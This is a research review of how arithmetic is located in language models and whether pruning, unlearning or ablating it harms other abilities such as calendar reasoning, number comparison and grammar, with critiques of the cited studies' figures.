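Christ and colleagues tested five models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters: Phi 1.5, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 500 GSM8K training problems and 500 items from either MMLU or RACE, a reading-comprehension test, to select which weights to prune. They then tested each pruned model on 200 other GSM8K problems, giving it eight worked examples in the prompt and letting it write out its steps. They did this five times with different samples.

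Christ and colleagues pruned around 20 million weights from Llama 3.2 1B, or 1.51% of the model's weights when they used MMLU as the general text and 1.84% when they used RACE. The model lost nearly all of its ability to solve GSM8K problems, but its scores on MMLU and RACE fell about as much as they did when the same number of random weights were pruned. The results followed the same pattern in the other four models.

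The subtraction matters. When the researchers pruned the whole mathematics list, performance collapsed on MMLU and RACE as well as on GSM8K. In Llama 3.2 1B, more than four-fifths of the weights on the mathematics list were also on the general list. The researchers also tried LAPE, a method for finding whole neurons that are active mainly on one kind of text, but found none that mattered much for mathematics.

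The researchers then tested the pruned models on eight tasks they hadn't used to select the weights. The models failed on all three mathematical tasks, which were EGSM (more school word problems), MathQA (multiple-choice word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They mostly kept their performance on the other five, which cover common sense, pronouns, dialogue and predicting encyclopedia text. The dialogue test is uninformative, because models got the same score on it whatever the researchers pruned, and were probably guessing even before pruning. The result also held when the researchers selected the weights with MATH problems instead of GSM8K.

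A single GSM8K problem and a single general item were enough to find weights whose removal destroyed GSM8K performance, though the damage to other abilities was greater, especially on MMLU. A problem like Betty's involves only a few calculations, such as 100 / 2 and 2 × 15, so if it can be used to find weights that matter for all the other problems, those weights probably handle what the problems have in common, such as reading quantities or writing a solution in steps. They are less likely to resemble the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found, which respond to particular ranges of results.

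The weights MathNeuro selected from different random sets of samples overlapped by about 95% when each set had 100 or more samples. The selected weights were spread roughly evenly over the layers of Llama 3.2 1B, partly because MathNeuro takes the same percentage of each layer's weights as candidates before the subtraction. Christ and colleagues interpret the even spread as a sign that the model distributes mathematical reasoning throughout its parameters. Because the method partly produces that spread, it is weak evidence against the studies that found calculation concentrated in the middle and later layers.

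### How selective the loss was

Christ and colleagues tried eight values of $K$ from 0.01% to 15% and reported the one that worked best for each model. The best value was 15% for Llama 3.2 1B, 5% for Phi 1.5 and Gemma 2 2B, 1% or 2.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, and 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Picking the best of eight results makes a method look somewhat better than it is, particularly with only 200 test problems. The experiments with unseen tasks and with MATH are a useful check on this bias, because the researchers had chosen $K$ from the earlier results.

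A floor effect also makes the losses outside mathematics look smaller. When Shomali and colleagues repeated the experiment with three models in June 2026, the intact Llama 3.2 1B scored 34.0% on GSM8K and 37.9% on RACE. Guessing among four options gives 25% on RACE, so damage that wiped out both abilities would lower the GSM8K score by about 34 points and the RACE score by only about 13. Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.8% on RACE, about 20 points above chance. The floor can't explain everything, since pruning the full mathematics list did far more harm to RACE and MMLU than MathNeuro did.

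The random control is also lenient, because MathNeuro's weights all come from the top of the ranking, while most random weights are small or have weak inputs. Models can work without many of their parts. Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed roughly 30% to 35% of the neurons from models specialised for mathematics or code, choosing the less critical ones, and the models kept a significant part of their performance. A harder test of MathNeuro would prune weights that rank high for reading but not for mathematics. If this impaired reading but not GSM8K performance, the two results together would be a double dissociation. Christ and colleagues leave the search for weights specific to other tasks to future work.

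Their general text, MMLU, includes questions on algebra, statistics and physics, so some weights that matter for mathematics may have ended up on the general list and escaped pruning. Shomali and colleagues removed those and other quantitative subjects before computing the scores. They still found that pruning reduced performance on GSM8K much more than on MMLU or RACE, so the main result doesn't seem to depend on including quantitative questions in the general text.

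### Could the pruned model still calculate?

Before pruning, Llama 3.2 1B solved Betty's problem. After pruning with RACE as the general text, it correctly stated that the wallet costs $100, then kept repeating that her parents or grandparents had given her $15. With MMLU as the general text, it wrote that the grandparents gave twice as much as the parents, "which is $15", and then kept repeating itself.

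The first of these answers contains no calculation, and the model never reached the step of adding 50 and 15. In the second, the model may have doubled incorrectly or lost track of what it was supposed to double. The same pruned models wrote fluent paragraphs in response to a question about a medical diagnosis, so they could still produce coherent text. They may have lost the ability to calculate, to plan a solution, or to continue a chain of numerical steps without repeating themselves.

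Testing the pruned model on bare arithmetic problems would help to separate these possibilities, but none of the four mathematics tests consists of such problems. If the model could still complete "226 − 68 =", MathNeuro would have removed something other than arithmetic. It would also be useful to ask the model only for the expression for a word problem, as Cheng and colleagues did with the problem about Weng's pay.

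Making the selected weights larger provides some indirect evidence that they affect arithmetic. Christ and colleagues multiplied them by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the 8-billion-parameter model, and GSM8K accuracy rose by 3 to 6 percentage points. Shomali and colleagues did the same and looked at the problems that a model now solved. The reasoning was mostly unchanged, and the improvement came mainly from fixing calculation errors. So at least some of these weights probably affect arithmetic, but the evidence is thin. On the English problems, Llama 3.2 1B improved by at most 9.7% of its original score, or six or seven problems out of 200, and the larger models improved less.

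When Shomali and colleagues pruned about 16,000 of the selected weights in Qwen3 4B, its GSM8K score rose substantially under the strict scoring rule but only marginally under the looser one. The pruned model corrected a few calculations, but mostly it had started to imitate the worked examples in the prompt, writing shorter solutions and ending them with the required wording. Pruning "mathematics weights" can therefore raise a score by changing how a model writes its answers, and presumably it can lower one in the same way.

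Mathematical ability seems to be spread across the selected weights rather than concentrated in a small core. When Shomali and colleagues pruned random fractions of these weights, GSM8K accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the fraction, and it hardly mattered which ones they pruned. Finding and pruning only half of the weights should therefore produce only about half of the loss. On simple sums, by contrast, a handful of attention heads can account for most of the loss.

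The weights also differ between languages. When the same study translated GSM8K into German, French and Hindi, the weights selected for each language overlapped only partly, with the most overlap in the middle layers. English had the most selected weights and Hindi the fewest, in line with how well the models did in each language. Pruning weights found with English problems might therefore leave some mathematical ability in Hindi, although the models had less to begin with (Llama 3.2 1B solved only 14.5% of the Hindi problems).

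### Pruning neurons, adjusting them, or refusing to answer

Another approach is Selective Pruning, which removes the feed-forward neurons that matter much more for a skill to be forgotten than for a skill to be kept. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) proposed it in *Dissecting Language Models*. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) compared it with two methods of their own on Gemma-2B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. They used GSM8K to represent mathematics and MBPP, a set of short programming problems, to represent Python coding.

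Selective Pruning worked well in one direction, where it removed mathematics from models and preserved coding. But when the researchers used it to remove coding and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense, even after losing just 0.01% of their neurons. This is at best a single dissociation. Li, Sun and Weng think the two skills share neurons. In Gemma-2B they show two neurons that respond strongly to programming keywords and less strongly to numbers, and pruning such a neuron removes both functions.

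Coding and mathematics may still be separable despite this failure. *Reveal and Release* (2025) used further training instead of pruning. It reduced a model's score on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more test cases, to zero, while the model's GSM8K score stayed level with that of the best competing method.

Li, Sun and Weng's first method, Neuron Adjust, changes a neuron's activity instead of deleting the neuron. They record each neuron's input signal, before the activation function, on both skills and summarise it with a mean and a standard deviation: $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ for the skill to forget, $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ for the skill to retain. While the model runs, they check whether each new value $v$ looks more like the first skill or the second. If it looks more like the skill to forget, they usually replace it with

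$$v_{\text{new}} = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v - \mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

Suppose that a neuron's signal averages 4 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1, and 1 on coding, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 5 is far more typical of mathematics than of coding, and is one standard deviation above the mathematics mean. The method replaces it with 0.5, which is one standard deviation below the coding mean. The new value is in the normal range for coding, and its deviation from the mean has the opposite sign. The method is more likely to replace a value the more typical of mathematics it is.

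The researchers adjusted between 0.5% and 3% of the neurons. Adjusting more of them caused more forgetting and slightly more damage to coding, but had little effect on MMLU scores. Unlike Selective Pruning, the method could also remove coding ability without making the model's output nonsensical.

Their second method, Key Space Detection, blocks mathematics queries without changing any neurons. The researchers record the activity of all the neurons in a feed-forward layer at the last token of each GSM8K question. They then define a box that extends a fixed number of standard deviations from the average in each direction. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box of 15 standard deviations contained nearly all of the mathematics questions, and somewhat larger boxes, up to about 20, contained all of them. None of these boxes contained any coding questions. If a new query falls inside the box, the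 software stops the model and returns the message "Your query is not valid."

The researchers also used boxes for mathematics and coding at the same time, in Llama-3-70B.

| Llama-3-70B | GSM8K | MBPP | MBPP+ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.5% | 61.1% | 51.1% | 64.9% |
| With Key Space Detection | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 64.8% |

These are the cleanest results of any method here, but they don't show that the model has lost any ability, because the method leaves every weight unchanged. It detects a type of question and refuses to answer it, so anyone who can run the model without the detector gets the full skill back.

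The MMLU score is further evidence of this. A model that had lost its mathematics should do worse on MMLU's mathematical subjects, but the total score fell by only 0.1 points. Most of those questions probably fell outside the box, so the model answered them as usual. Li, Sun and Weng point out that their method can't affect a query outside the box, which protects the skills they want to keep. But the model may still answer a bare sum, or a calculation inside a question about something else, if it doesn't look enough like a GSM8K problem.

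Their procedure slightly favours their own methods. They ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, and they set the size of the box so that Key Space Detection would make the model forget at least as much as Neuron Adjust did. Neither choice could explain a fall from 61.1% to 0.5%, but either could hide some damage to the other skills.

### Removing some areas of mathematics and keeping others

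A narrower task is to remove, say, geometry while keeping algebra. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues tried this in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (June 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked GSM8K solutions, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check. Next, they tried to remove the model's ability in three areas of the MATH benchmark (geometry, number theory, and counting and probability) without harming its performance in the other areas or on GSM8K.

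The standard tool is gradient ascent. It changes the weights in the opposite direction to ordinary training, making correct solutions in the three unwanted areas less likely. Zhou and colleagues first applied it to all the model's weights, then tried their own method, MAST, which applies it only to selected attention matrices. The table gives the number of problems the model solved.

| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Areas to forget (of 150) | Other MATH areas (of 200) | GSM8K (of 256) |
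|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 34 | 58 | 124 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45 | 77 | 188 |
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 22 | 56 | 172 |
| MAST, same strength | 37 | 76 | 190 |
| MAST, twice the strength | 28 | 71 | 182 |

Gradient ascent on all weights halved the model's score in the unwanted areas, but it also reduced the number of other MATH problems the model could solve by more than a quarter. A slightly larger step size destroyed the model's mathematical ability, leaving 0, 7 and 13 correct answers in the three columns. A smaller one removed only three of the 45 correct answers in the unwanted areas. Adding training on the material the researchers wanted to keep reduced the damage to other mathematics, but the model then forgot only one unwanted problem instead of 23.

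MAST had a much better balance. At the same strength, the model solved eight fewer problems in the unwanted areas with almost no loss elsewhere, though it was still slightly better at those areas than before any of the extra training. At twice the strength, it solved 17 fewer, or 38% of the original 45, and lost about 8% of the other MATH problems and 3% of GSM8K. This loss was selective but modest. At three times the strength, MAST also wrecked the model, which then solved 2, 12 and 58 problems. No setting removed the three areas completely and kept the rest, probably because geometry and algebra problems rely on much of the same reading, planning and arithmetic.

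MAST chooses matrices with the score

$$s_t = \rho_t \cdot \log\left(1 + \lVert \Delta_t \rVert_F^2\right) \cdot \left(1 + |c_t|\right)$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the change that reinforcement learning made to matrix $t$ and $\lVert \Delta_t \rVert_F$ is its overall size. The factor $\rho_t$ is the fraction of the change that lies outside the original matrix's main directions, and $c_t$ measures how closely the change lines up with the gradient for the material to forget. Zhou and colleagues regard all three as signs of where reinforcement learning altered the model's reasoning. But they report an overall $\rho$ of 0.9998 and an alignment of only 0.005, so in practice the ranking probably comes down to the size of the change. The matrices that MAST ranked highest are also physically larger than the ones it tended to leave out, which may be enough to explain their position.

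The selection isn't very narrow either, since it includes 96 of the model's 112 attention matrices. Any random set of 96 would have at least 80 matrices in common with it. Zhou and colleagues tested such random sets, and at a similar level of forgetting the models solved 182 to 186 GSM8K problems, compared with 190 for MAST. So the ranking helps a little, but much of the benefit over ordinary gradient ascent may come from leaving the feed-forward layers unchanged.

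The results were weaker in a second model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. MAST kept performance on the easy word problems of GSM8K intact, with 176 correct answers compared with 171 before. But it did not selectively remove the unwanted areas of the harder MATH problems. The score in those areas fell by 22%, from 41 to 32, while the score in the other areas fell by 23%, from 74 to 57. Gradient ascent on all weights was worse, and at the same strength it left the model with 40 correct answers on GSM8K.

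Zhou and colleagues also gave the first model 1,000 MMLU questions. It scored 38.1% before any unlearning, 37.7% after MAST and 37.6% after gradient ascent on all weights. MMLU can therefore miss collateral damage, because the gradient ascent version had lost more than a quarter of the MATH problems it was supposed to keep. A stable MMLU score in the pruning studies is also weaker evidence against collateral damage than it appears, at least where the ability at risk is writing out a chain of reasoning.

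Finally, the researchers measured the probabilities that the unlearned models assigned to the correct solutions and the correct final answers. Both kinds of gradient ascent made the written solutions less likely, as intended, but made the short final answers more likely. After gradient ascent on all weights, the probability of each answer token rose by a factor of about 2.7 on average, even though the model solved only half as many of these problems as before.

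## Do other uses of numbers survive?

A model that can no longer subtract 68 from 226 might still pick the larger of the two numbers, continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, find a price in a paragraph, or work out which day comes three days after Friday. Studies that ablate arithmetic components rarely test these other tasks, so much of the evidence comes from separate studies that traced the components each task uses.

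Nearly every task that involves numbers needs some way to represent them, and many need attention heads to move them to a later token. Fewer tasks need the neurons that combine two numbers into a third. Ablating those neurons should therefore put fewer other abilities at risk than ablating the heads that move the operands.

### Continuing a sequence

An early study of how models continue sequences also ended up breaking arithmetic. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) looked for the heads that Llama-2-7B (Zhang and colleagues' LLaMA2-7B) needs to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. They replaced one component at a time with its average activity on scrambled sequences, such as "8 1 4" in place of "1 2 3", and dropped it from the circuit if the model still performed well enough. About 80 to 90 of the 1,024 heads remained for each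 kind of sequence, and 16 were common to all three.

The researchers then set each of these groups of heads to zero and gave the model 50 prompts of each type. The table shows the percentage it got wrong. The last column gives the average for 50 random sets of 100 heads, none of which included the 16 common heads.

| Prompts | Numeral heads off | Number-word heads off | Month heads off | 100 random heads off |
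|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences with steps of 1 | 96% | 100% | 98% | 3% |
| Sequences with steps of 2, 3, 10 or 100 | 96–100% | 100% | 100% | 4–28% |
| Two-digit addition | 98% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 96% | 92% | 94% | 20% |
| One-digit addition | 62% | 46% | 92% | 16% |
| One-digit subtraction | 72% | 46% | 74% | 12% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that sequences, addition and subtraction share circuits. Some sharing is likely, because ablating the chosen heads has a much larger effect than ablating random ones. But the ablation is large, and zeroing even 100 random heads, a tenth of the model's total, makes it fail a third of two-digit additions. In the same model, Zhang and colleagues lowered accuracy on sums by 69% by ablating only ten well-chosen heads. A random set of 100 heads has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one of the four heads they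 singled out for carrying operands and operators, so some of the random ablations probably removed heads used for arithmetic.

The one-digit sums are another reason for caution. Zeroing the month heads spoiled 92% of one-digit additions, while zeroing the numeral heads spoiled 62%. If these lesions harmed arithmetic mainly by removing components for numerals, zeroing the numeral heads should have done at least as much damage. General damage could explain some of this, but Lan and colleagues didn't report results on any task unrelated to numbers or sequences, so it is hard to tell how much else the model had lost.

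There is limited evidence from one prompt, which asked for a list of the months. With the numeral heads off, the model stopped at June, and with the number-word heads off, it stopped at February. With the month heads off, it repeated months and skipped from May to August, but it had evidently identified the task as listing months. With 86 random heads off, the model kept the right order in 47 of 50 trials.

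The experiment also leaves open whether sequences fail without the arithmetic heads, which a developer who wants to remove arithmetic would need to know. It shows the reverse, that arithmetic fails without the sequence heads. Zhang and colleagues' ten heads would be a good place to start, but the team didn't test the ablated model on sequences.

### Heads that count on by one

There is reason to think simple counting could survive. Head 20.17, the most important head in Lan and colleagues' Llama circuits, attends to the last item in a sequence and raises the score of the next one. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) call this kind of head a successor head in *Successor Heads*, and found them in models of 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2.

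To test a head, Gould and colleagues pass a single token, such as "Monday", through the model's first feed-forward layer and then through the weights that determine what the head copies. They convert the result directly into scores for possible next tokens. If "Tuesday" scores highest among the days, the head has incremented the input. A successor head does this for more than half of the numbers, days, months, letters and similar items in the test. The test uses neither a second operand nor the later feed-forward layers that form sums.

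The same head can handle "2", "32", "February" and "second" because their vectors share a component that represents a last digit of 2. When Gould and colleagues replaced the component for 5 with the one for 7 in Pythia-1.4B's vector for "fifth", the head favoured "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such swaps worked 89% of the time for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% of the time for months. They failed for days and letters, so the shared representation doesn't cover every ordered list.

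This last-digit code resembles the ten-position dial in the clock account of addition. Removing the code would probably damage both counting and adding. Zeroing the neurons that add two numbers might leave counting intact, since a successor head doesn't depend on their output.

A successor head is also a poor target for removing only number skills. The one in Pythia-1.4B helps form acronyms too, for example by promoting "AP" after "access points (". By one measure, incrementing accounted for only 38% of the head's benefit on ordinary text.

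But counting in a whole model takes more than this one head. In GPT-2 small, Lan and colleagues found that the next numeral usually became the top prediction only after the feed-forward part of layer 9. They suspect this layer contributes more to the prediction than the successor head, which may just strengthen the answer or act as a backup. The ability to continue sequences with larger steps is even less likely to survive the ablation. To continue 2, 4, 6, a model has to work out the step and add it, unless it has memorised the sequence.

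### Months, weekdays and clock times

Calendar questions provide the most direct evidence of overlap. In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues showed that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by working out 8 + 6 = 14 and then converting 14 into February. It does not move six places round a circle, even though it represents the months in one, with December next to January.

The researchers first located the step where the model combines the two inputs. The training procedure that finds the directions for a sum can also find those for the starting month, the number of months to add, or the answer. They could then swap one of these between prompts. If they take the starting month from "six months after October" and insert it into "two months after April", the model should answer December, two months after October.

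At the last token, swapping the month or the number just before the feed-forward part of layer 18 worked more than 95% of the time. Immediately after that part, swapping the month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the answer worked almost every time, so layer 18 had combined the inputs. But the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

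To see what layer 18 produces, the researchers swapped its results between calendar questions and ordinary sums. When they inserted the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. When they inserted the result of "six months after August" into a sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never answered with a month.

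In the reverse swap, the model also gave different numbers for sums that end on the same month, such as 9 and 21, which both correspond to September. A position on a twelve-month circle could not tell these sums apart. For questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still recovered the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases, so the model could add but had trouble converting the total into a month. This fits its accuracy on the intact task, which was 100% when the total was 12 or less and only 55% when it had to go past December.

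Lan and colleagues had speculated that Llama-2-7B might convert months into numbers, add them and convert the sum back into a month. Feucht and colleagues later found evidence for this in a newer model and traced the addition to particular neurons. Using the method that had picked out the 28 addition neurons in layer 18, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these except one for hours were among the 28.

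If a model uses the same neurons to add months and to add numbers, then removing addition should remove calendar reasoning too. The researchers tested this by zeroing all 28 neurons. The calendar questions in this table go forward by at most one full cycle, for example 12 months.

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons zeroed | Guessing | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 0.5% | 75% |
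| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 14% | 66% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 8% | 61% |
| Hours on a 24-hour clock | 93% | 51% | 4% | 48% |

The prediction holds fairly well. Calendar reasoning gets much worse, though less so than addition. The last column corrects for guessing, which would otherwise make the weekday loss look smaller because there are only seven possible answers. Ablating the neurons also lowers accuracy when the question is worded differently. It fell from 95% to 50% on one version that begins by stating today's weekday.

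It is less clear why the ablated model still answers so many calendar questions correctly. The addition problems go up to 100 + 100, while the calendar questions involve much smaller sums, which the rest of the model may handle more easily. The model may also have memorised answers such as the day after Monday. Testing the ablated model on additions with equally small numbers would help separate these explanations. Reversing the sign of the 28 neurons' activity did more damage than zeroing them, leaving accuracy between 15% and 20% on the three calendar tasks. This suggests that the rest of the model usually can't overcome a wrong signal from these neurons.

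Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forward. They didn't test "four months before July" or "how many months from July to September?", which require something more like subtraction. The ablation also doesn't show whether the model can still identify March as the month after February, which a successor head could do without addition.

Smaller lesions in Llama-2-7B also affect dates. Lan and colleagues zeroed three heads that matter for sequences (5.25, 16.0 and 20.17) and tested the model on questions it normally answers correctly. It got 37% of the month questions wrong, compared with 13% when they zeroed three random heads. For questions about a date some days ahead, the figures were 24% and 9%. The wrong dates were often close. For example, the model gave September 12th instead of September 14th as the date 26 days after August 19th.

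Removing only three heads makes general damage a less likely explanation than it was for the larger lesions. But the researchers used only 43 month questions and 41 date questions, and they don't report how the same three-head lesion affected plain sums. The result links dates to counting in this model more clearly than it links them to addition.

### Addition in text without a sum

A model may also need to add when nobody has asked it an arithmetic question. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model that Anthropic released in 2024, has a feature that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A feature is a pattern of activity that a separately trained network picks out, and it need not correspond to a single neuron. This one is active on "36 + 59 =" and also in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict when an observation will end. If the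 observation starts at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted about 39 minutes, the next number is probably 45.

The feature is even active in academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and a model that has learned roughly when the journal began can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. Suppressing the feature changed the year the model predicted. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

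These are single examples, so they don't show how often ordinary text depends on addition. But they suggest that a model without addition would be slightly worse at predicting bibliographies, accounts and timetables. A general test of text prediction might count this as collateral damage, even though the developer meant to remove the skill involved. The same goes for the calendar questions, which are additions in another form, like the word problems and Python programs in Naganna and colleagues' work on shared neurons. Losing these abilities doesn't make an ablation less selective, but users would lose more than the phrase "two-digit sums" suggests.

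### Comparing sizes

The ability to compare numbers is more likely to survive. In people with one form of progressive aphasia, it held up relatively well while calculation suffered. A model could compare two numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign, but a rough estimate of their sizes is enough to tell that 60 is larger than 10.

The best-known early work is on GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and examined its predictions for the next two digits. The model assigned 82 percentage points more probability to years after 32 than to the other years. A few attention heads bring the 32 to the last token, where feed-forward layers 8 to 11 raise the scores of later years.

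To test this circuit, the researchers gave it the real sentence and gave the rest of the model a sentence about a war that began in a year ending in 01. The model kept 89.5% of the original gap in probability. When they swapped the two sentences, the gap reversed to −37 points. The circuit was therefore both sufficient and necessary in this test.

GPT-2 small makes these comparisons, but Huang found that it can hardly add, so comparing years doesn't require a working ability to add. This doesn't show that a model with both abilities handles them separately. GPT-2 small's comparison method is also rather crude. When a prompt gives the year something ended and the model has to fill in the year it started, the model uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts a later year.

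Comparison and counting seem to share a component in this model. Head 9.1 is part of Hanna and colleagues' greater-than circuit and is also the successor head that Lan and colleagues identified. But Lan's team found more differences than overlaps between the greater-than components and the sequence components. Hanna and colleagues also tried number patterns with one exact continuation, such as 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703. GPT-2 used a different set of heads and feed-forward layers for these, and didn't continue them reliably.

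Work on a much more capable model has since given a clearer picture. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the maximum of two two-digit numbers. One head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, where the model represents the size of each number along its own direction:

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

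Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert each number into a distance along its direction. The model also has a curved representation of numbers, like the spiral in the clock account, but these straight directions are enough to control the comparison. Six neurons in layer 14 handle limited ranges of numbers, and six in layer 15 combine their outputs into a single signal that indicates which number is larger.

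That signal contains the position of the larger number, not its value. The researchers took activity from a prompt with 60 and 10, where the first number is larger, and inserted it into a prompt with 3 and 10. The model then answered 3, the first number, although 10 is larger. Addition requires much more, because the model must produce a number that may not appear in the prompt.

This mechanism looks quite different from the one Feucht and colleagues found for addition, in which neurons act at the last token and their activity rises and falls periodically with the sum. In Qwen, the comparison is complete before the model reaches the last token. Many arithmetic experiments zero neurons only at the last token, which should therefore leave this comparison intact, but a permanent weight edit would apply at every token.

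However, the two accounts come from different models, and Qwen may add in some other way. Hindupur and colleagues also tested only pairs of numbers that differ by more than 10 and have different first digits. Telling 58 from 57 may require the more precise information that addition uses. Hindupur and colleagues also don't claim that the model needs the 12 neurons. Holding those neurons at their old values made the swaps much less effective, but the model might still compare numbers in another way without them.

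Quantities with units might seem to require multiplication, since 3 kilometres and 500 metres are hard to compare without converting one of them. *Language Models Compare Quantities* points to a shortcut. In Qwen3-4B-Base, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found separate directions for the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, both on a logarithmic scale. For the example above, these combine as

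$$\log_{10}\frac{3}{500} + \log_{10}\frac{1000}{1} \approx -2.2 + 3 = 0.8$$

The result is positive, so 3 kilometres is longer. Changing activity along these two directions steered the model's answers more accurately than changing its representation of each converted length, so the model seems to rely less on converting 3 kilometres to 3,000 metres. If so, it might still compare such lengths after losing the ability to multiply, but the experiment did not test this because it did not ablate anything.

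### Which abilities are at risk

The evidence varies widely by task. Researchers have properly tested only the forward calendar questions, by removing addition neurons and measuring the loss.

| Task | Overlap with arithmetic | Effect of ablating arithmetic components |
|---|---|---|
| Months, weekdays and hours, counting forward | Same neurons as addition in Llama-3.1-8B | Large loss, but well above guessing |
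| Calendar questions that count backward or ask for an interval | Unknown | Untested |
| Predicting years and times in references and tables | Same addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prediction changes in a reference; no broad test |
| Counting on by one | Similar last-digit code, but separate heads can do the counting | Untested; ablating sequence heads does harm sums |
| Sequences with larger steps | Probably substantial, since each step is an addition | Untested; ablating sequence heads does harm sums |
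| Comparing sizes | Apparently small, though no study has mapped both skills in one capable model | Untested |
| Reading a number from a text | Partial | Untested |

Reading a number from a text is the hardest of these to predict. Stolfo and colleagues found that retrieval in GPT-J depends much less than arithmetic does on the later feed-forward layers, so ablating those layers should do it fairly little harm. Removing heads that carry operands might harm retrieval more. But after Zhang and colleagues removed such heads from LLaMA2-7B, the model could still copy digits from the prompt, at least sometimes. A few hundred simple questions would settle whether it could copy the right ones when asked.

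## Do language and verbal reasoning survive?

Most of the studies that switched off arithmetic components did not check whether the model could still write a grammatical sentence or follow an argument. Nikankin and colleagues, Yu and Ananiadou, and Naganna and colleagues reported only arithmetic after their ablations, although Naganna's team posed some of the problems as stories and code. Feucht and colleagues added calendar questions, but these also involved addition. Zhang and colleagues did test their ablated model on the humanities part of MMLU, and Christ and colleagues relied mainly on MMLU and RACE. For most of the heads and neurons in this literature, the belief that language would survive their removal is therefore inferred from what they seem to do.

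### Can the arithmetic circuit do grammar?

In October 2026, Kisako and colleagues published a comparison of the circuits for sums and for grammar in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their ten tasks included three-number sums in digits and in words, school word problems, and turning an expression into words or back. In the three tasks that tested only language, the model had to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", "The mother cried because" with "she", and "Roses, and other" with "flower".

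A circuit in this study is a set of connections between components. For each task, the researchers used a gradient method to estimate how much each connection mattered, and kept the top 2.5%. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap was low for most pairs of tasks, except between the two kinds of sum and between the two tasks that convert expressions.

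They also tested whether the circuit for task B could perform task A. They ran the model on a prompt from task A and left B's connections alone, but gave all the other connections their activity from a counterfactual prompt. The score is

$$F(A,B) = \frac{m_B - m_{\text{cf}}}{m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{cf}}}$$

where $m$ is the lead of the right answer over the counterfactual prompt's answer. It is $m_{\text{intact}}$ in the intact model, $m_{\text{cf}}$ on the counterfactual prompt, and $m_B$ with only B's connections undisturbed. Suppose that the right answer leads by 4 points in the intact model and trails by 4 on the counterfactual prompt. A score of 0.60 then means that it leads by 0.8 points, and a score of 0.24 means that it trails by about 2.

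These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Circuit left working | Sums | Spelling out an expression | "are" or "is" | "she" or "he" | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out an expression | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| "are" or "is" | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| "she" or "he" | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
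| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic circuit is almost useless for the language tasks. It scored 0.13 or less on them in all five models, except on verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored 0.25 and the agreement circuit scored 1.60. The language circuits did somewhat better on sums, at least in the Llama and Qwen models, perhaps because some of their connections are needed for any prompt.

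Spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" as "two times one plus three" controls for the input. If the circuits depended only on the input, spelling out the expression and calculating it would use the same circuit. The arithmetic circuit scored only 0.40 on spelling, compared with 0.98 for the spelling circuit, so calculation seems to use connections of its own.

The control worked less well in the other direction, with the spelling circuit scoring 0.48 on sums, not far below the arithmetic circuit's 0.60. Kisako and colleagues suspect that 2.5% of the connections is more than spelling needs, since the models spell out nearly every expression correctly, and that the extra connections help with sums. When they instead used the smallest circuit that reached 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuit became worse at sums, and the separation between arithmetic and language remained.

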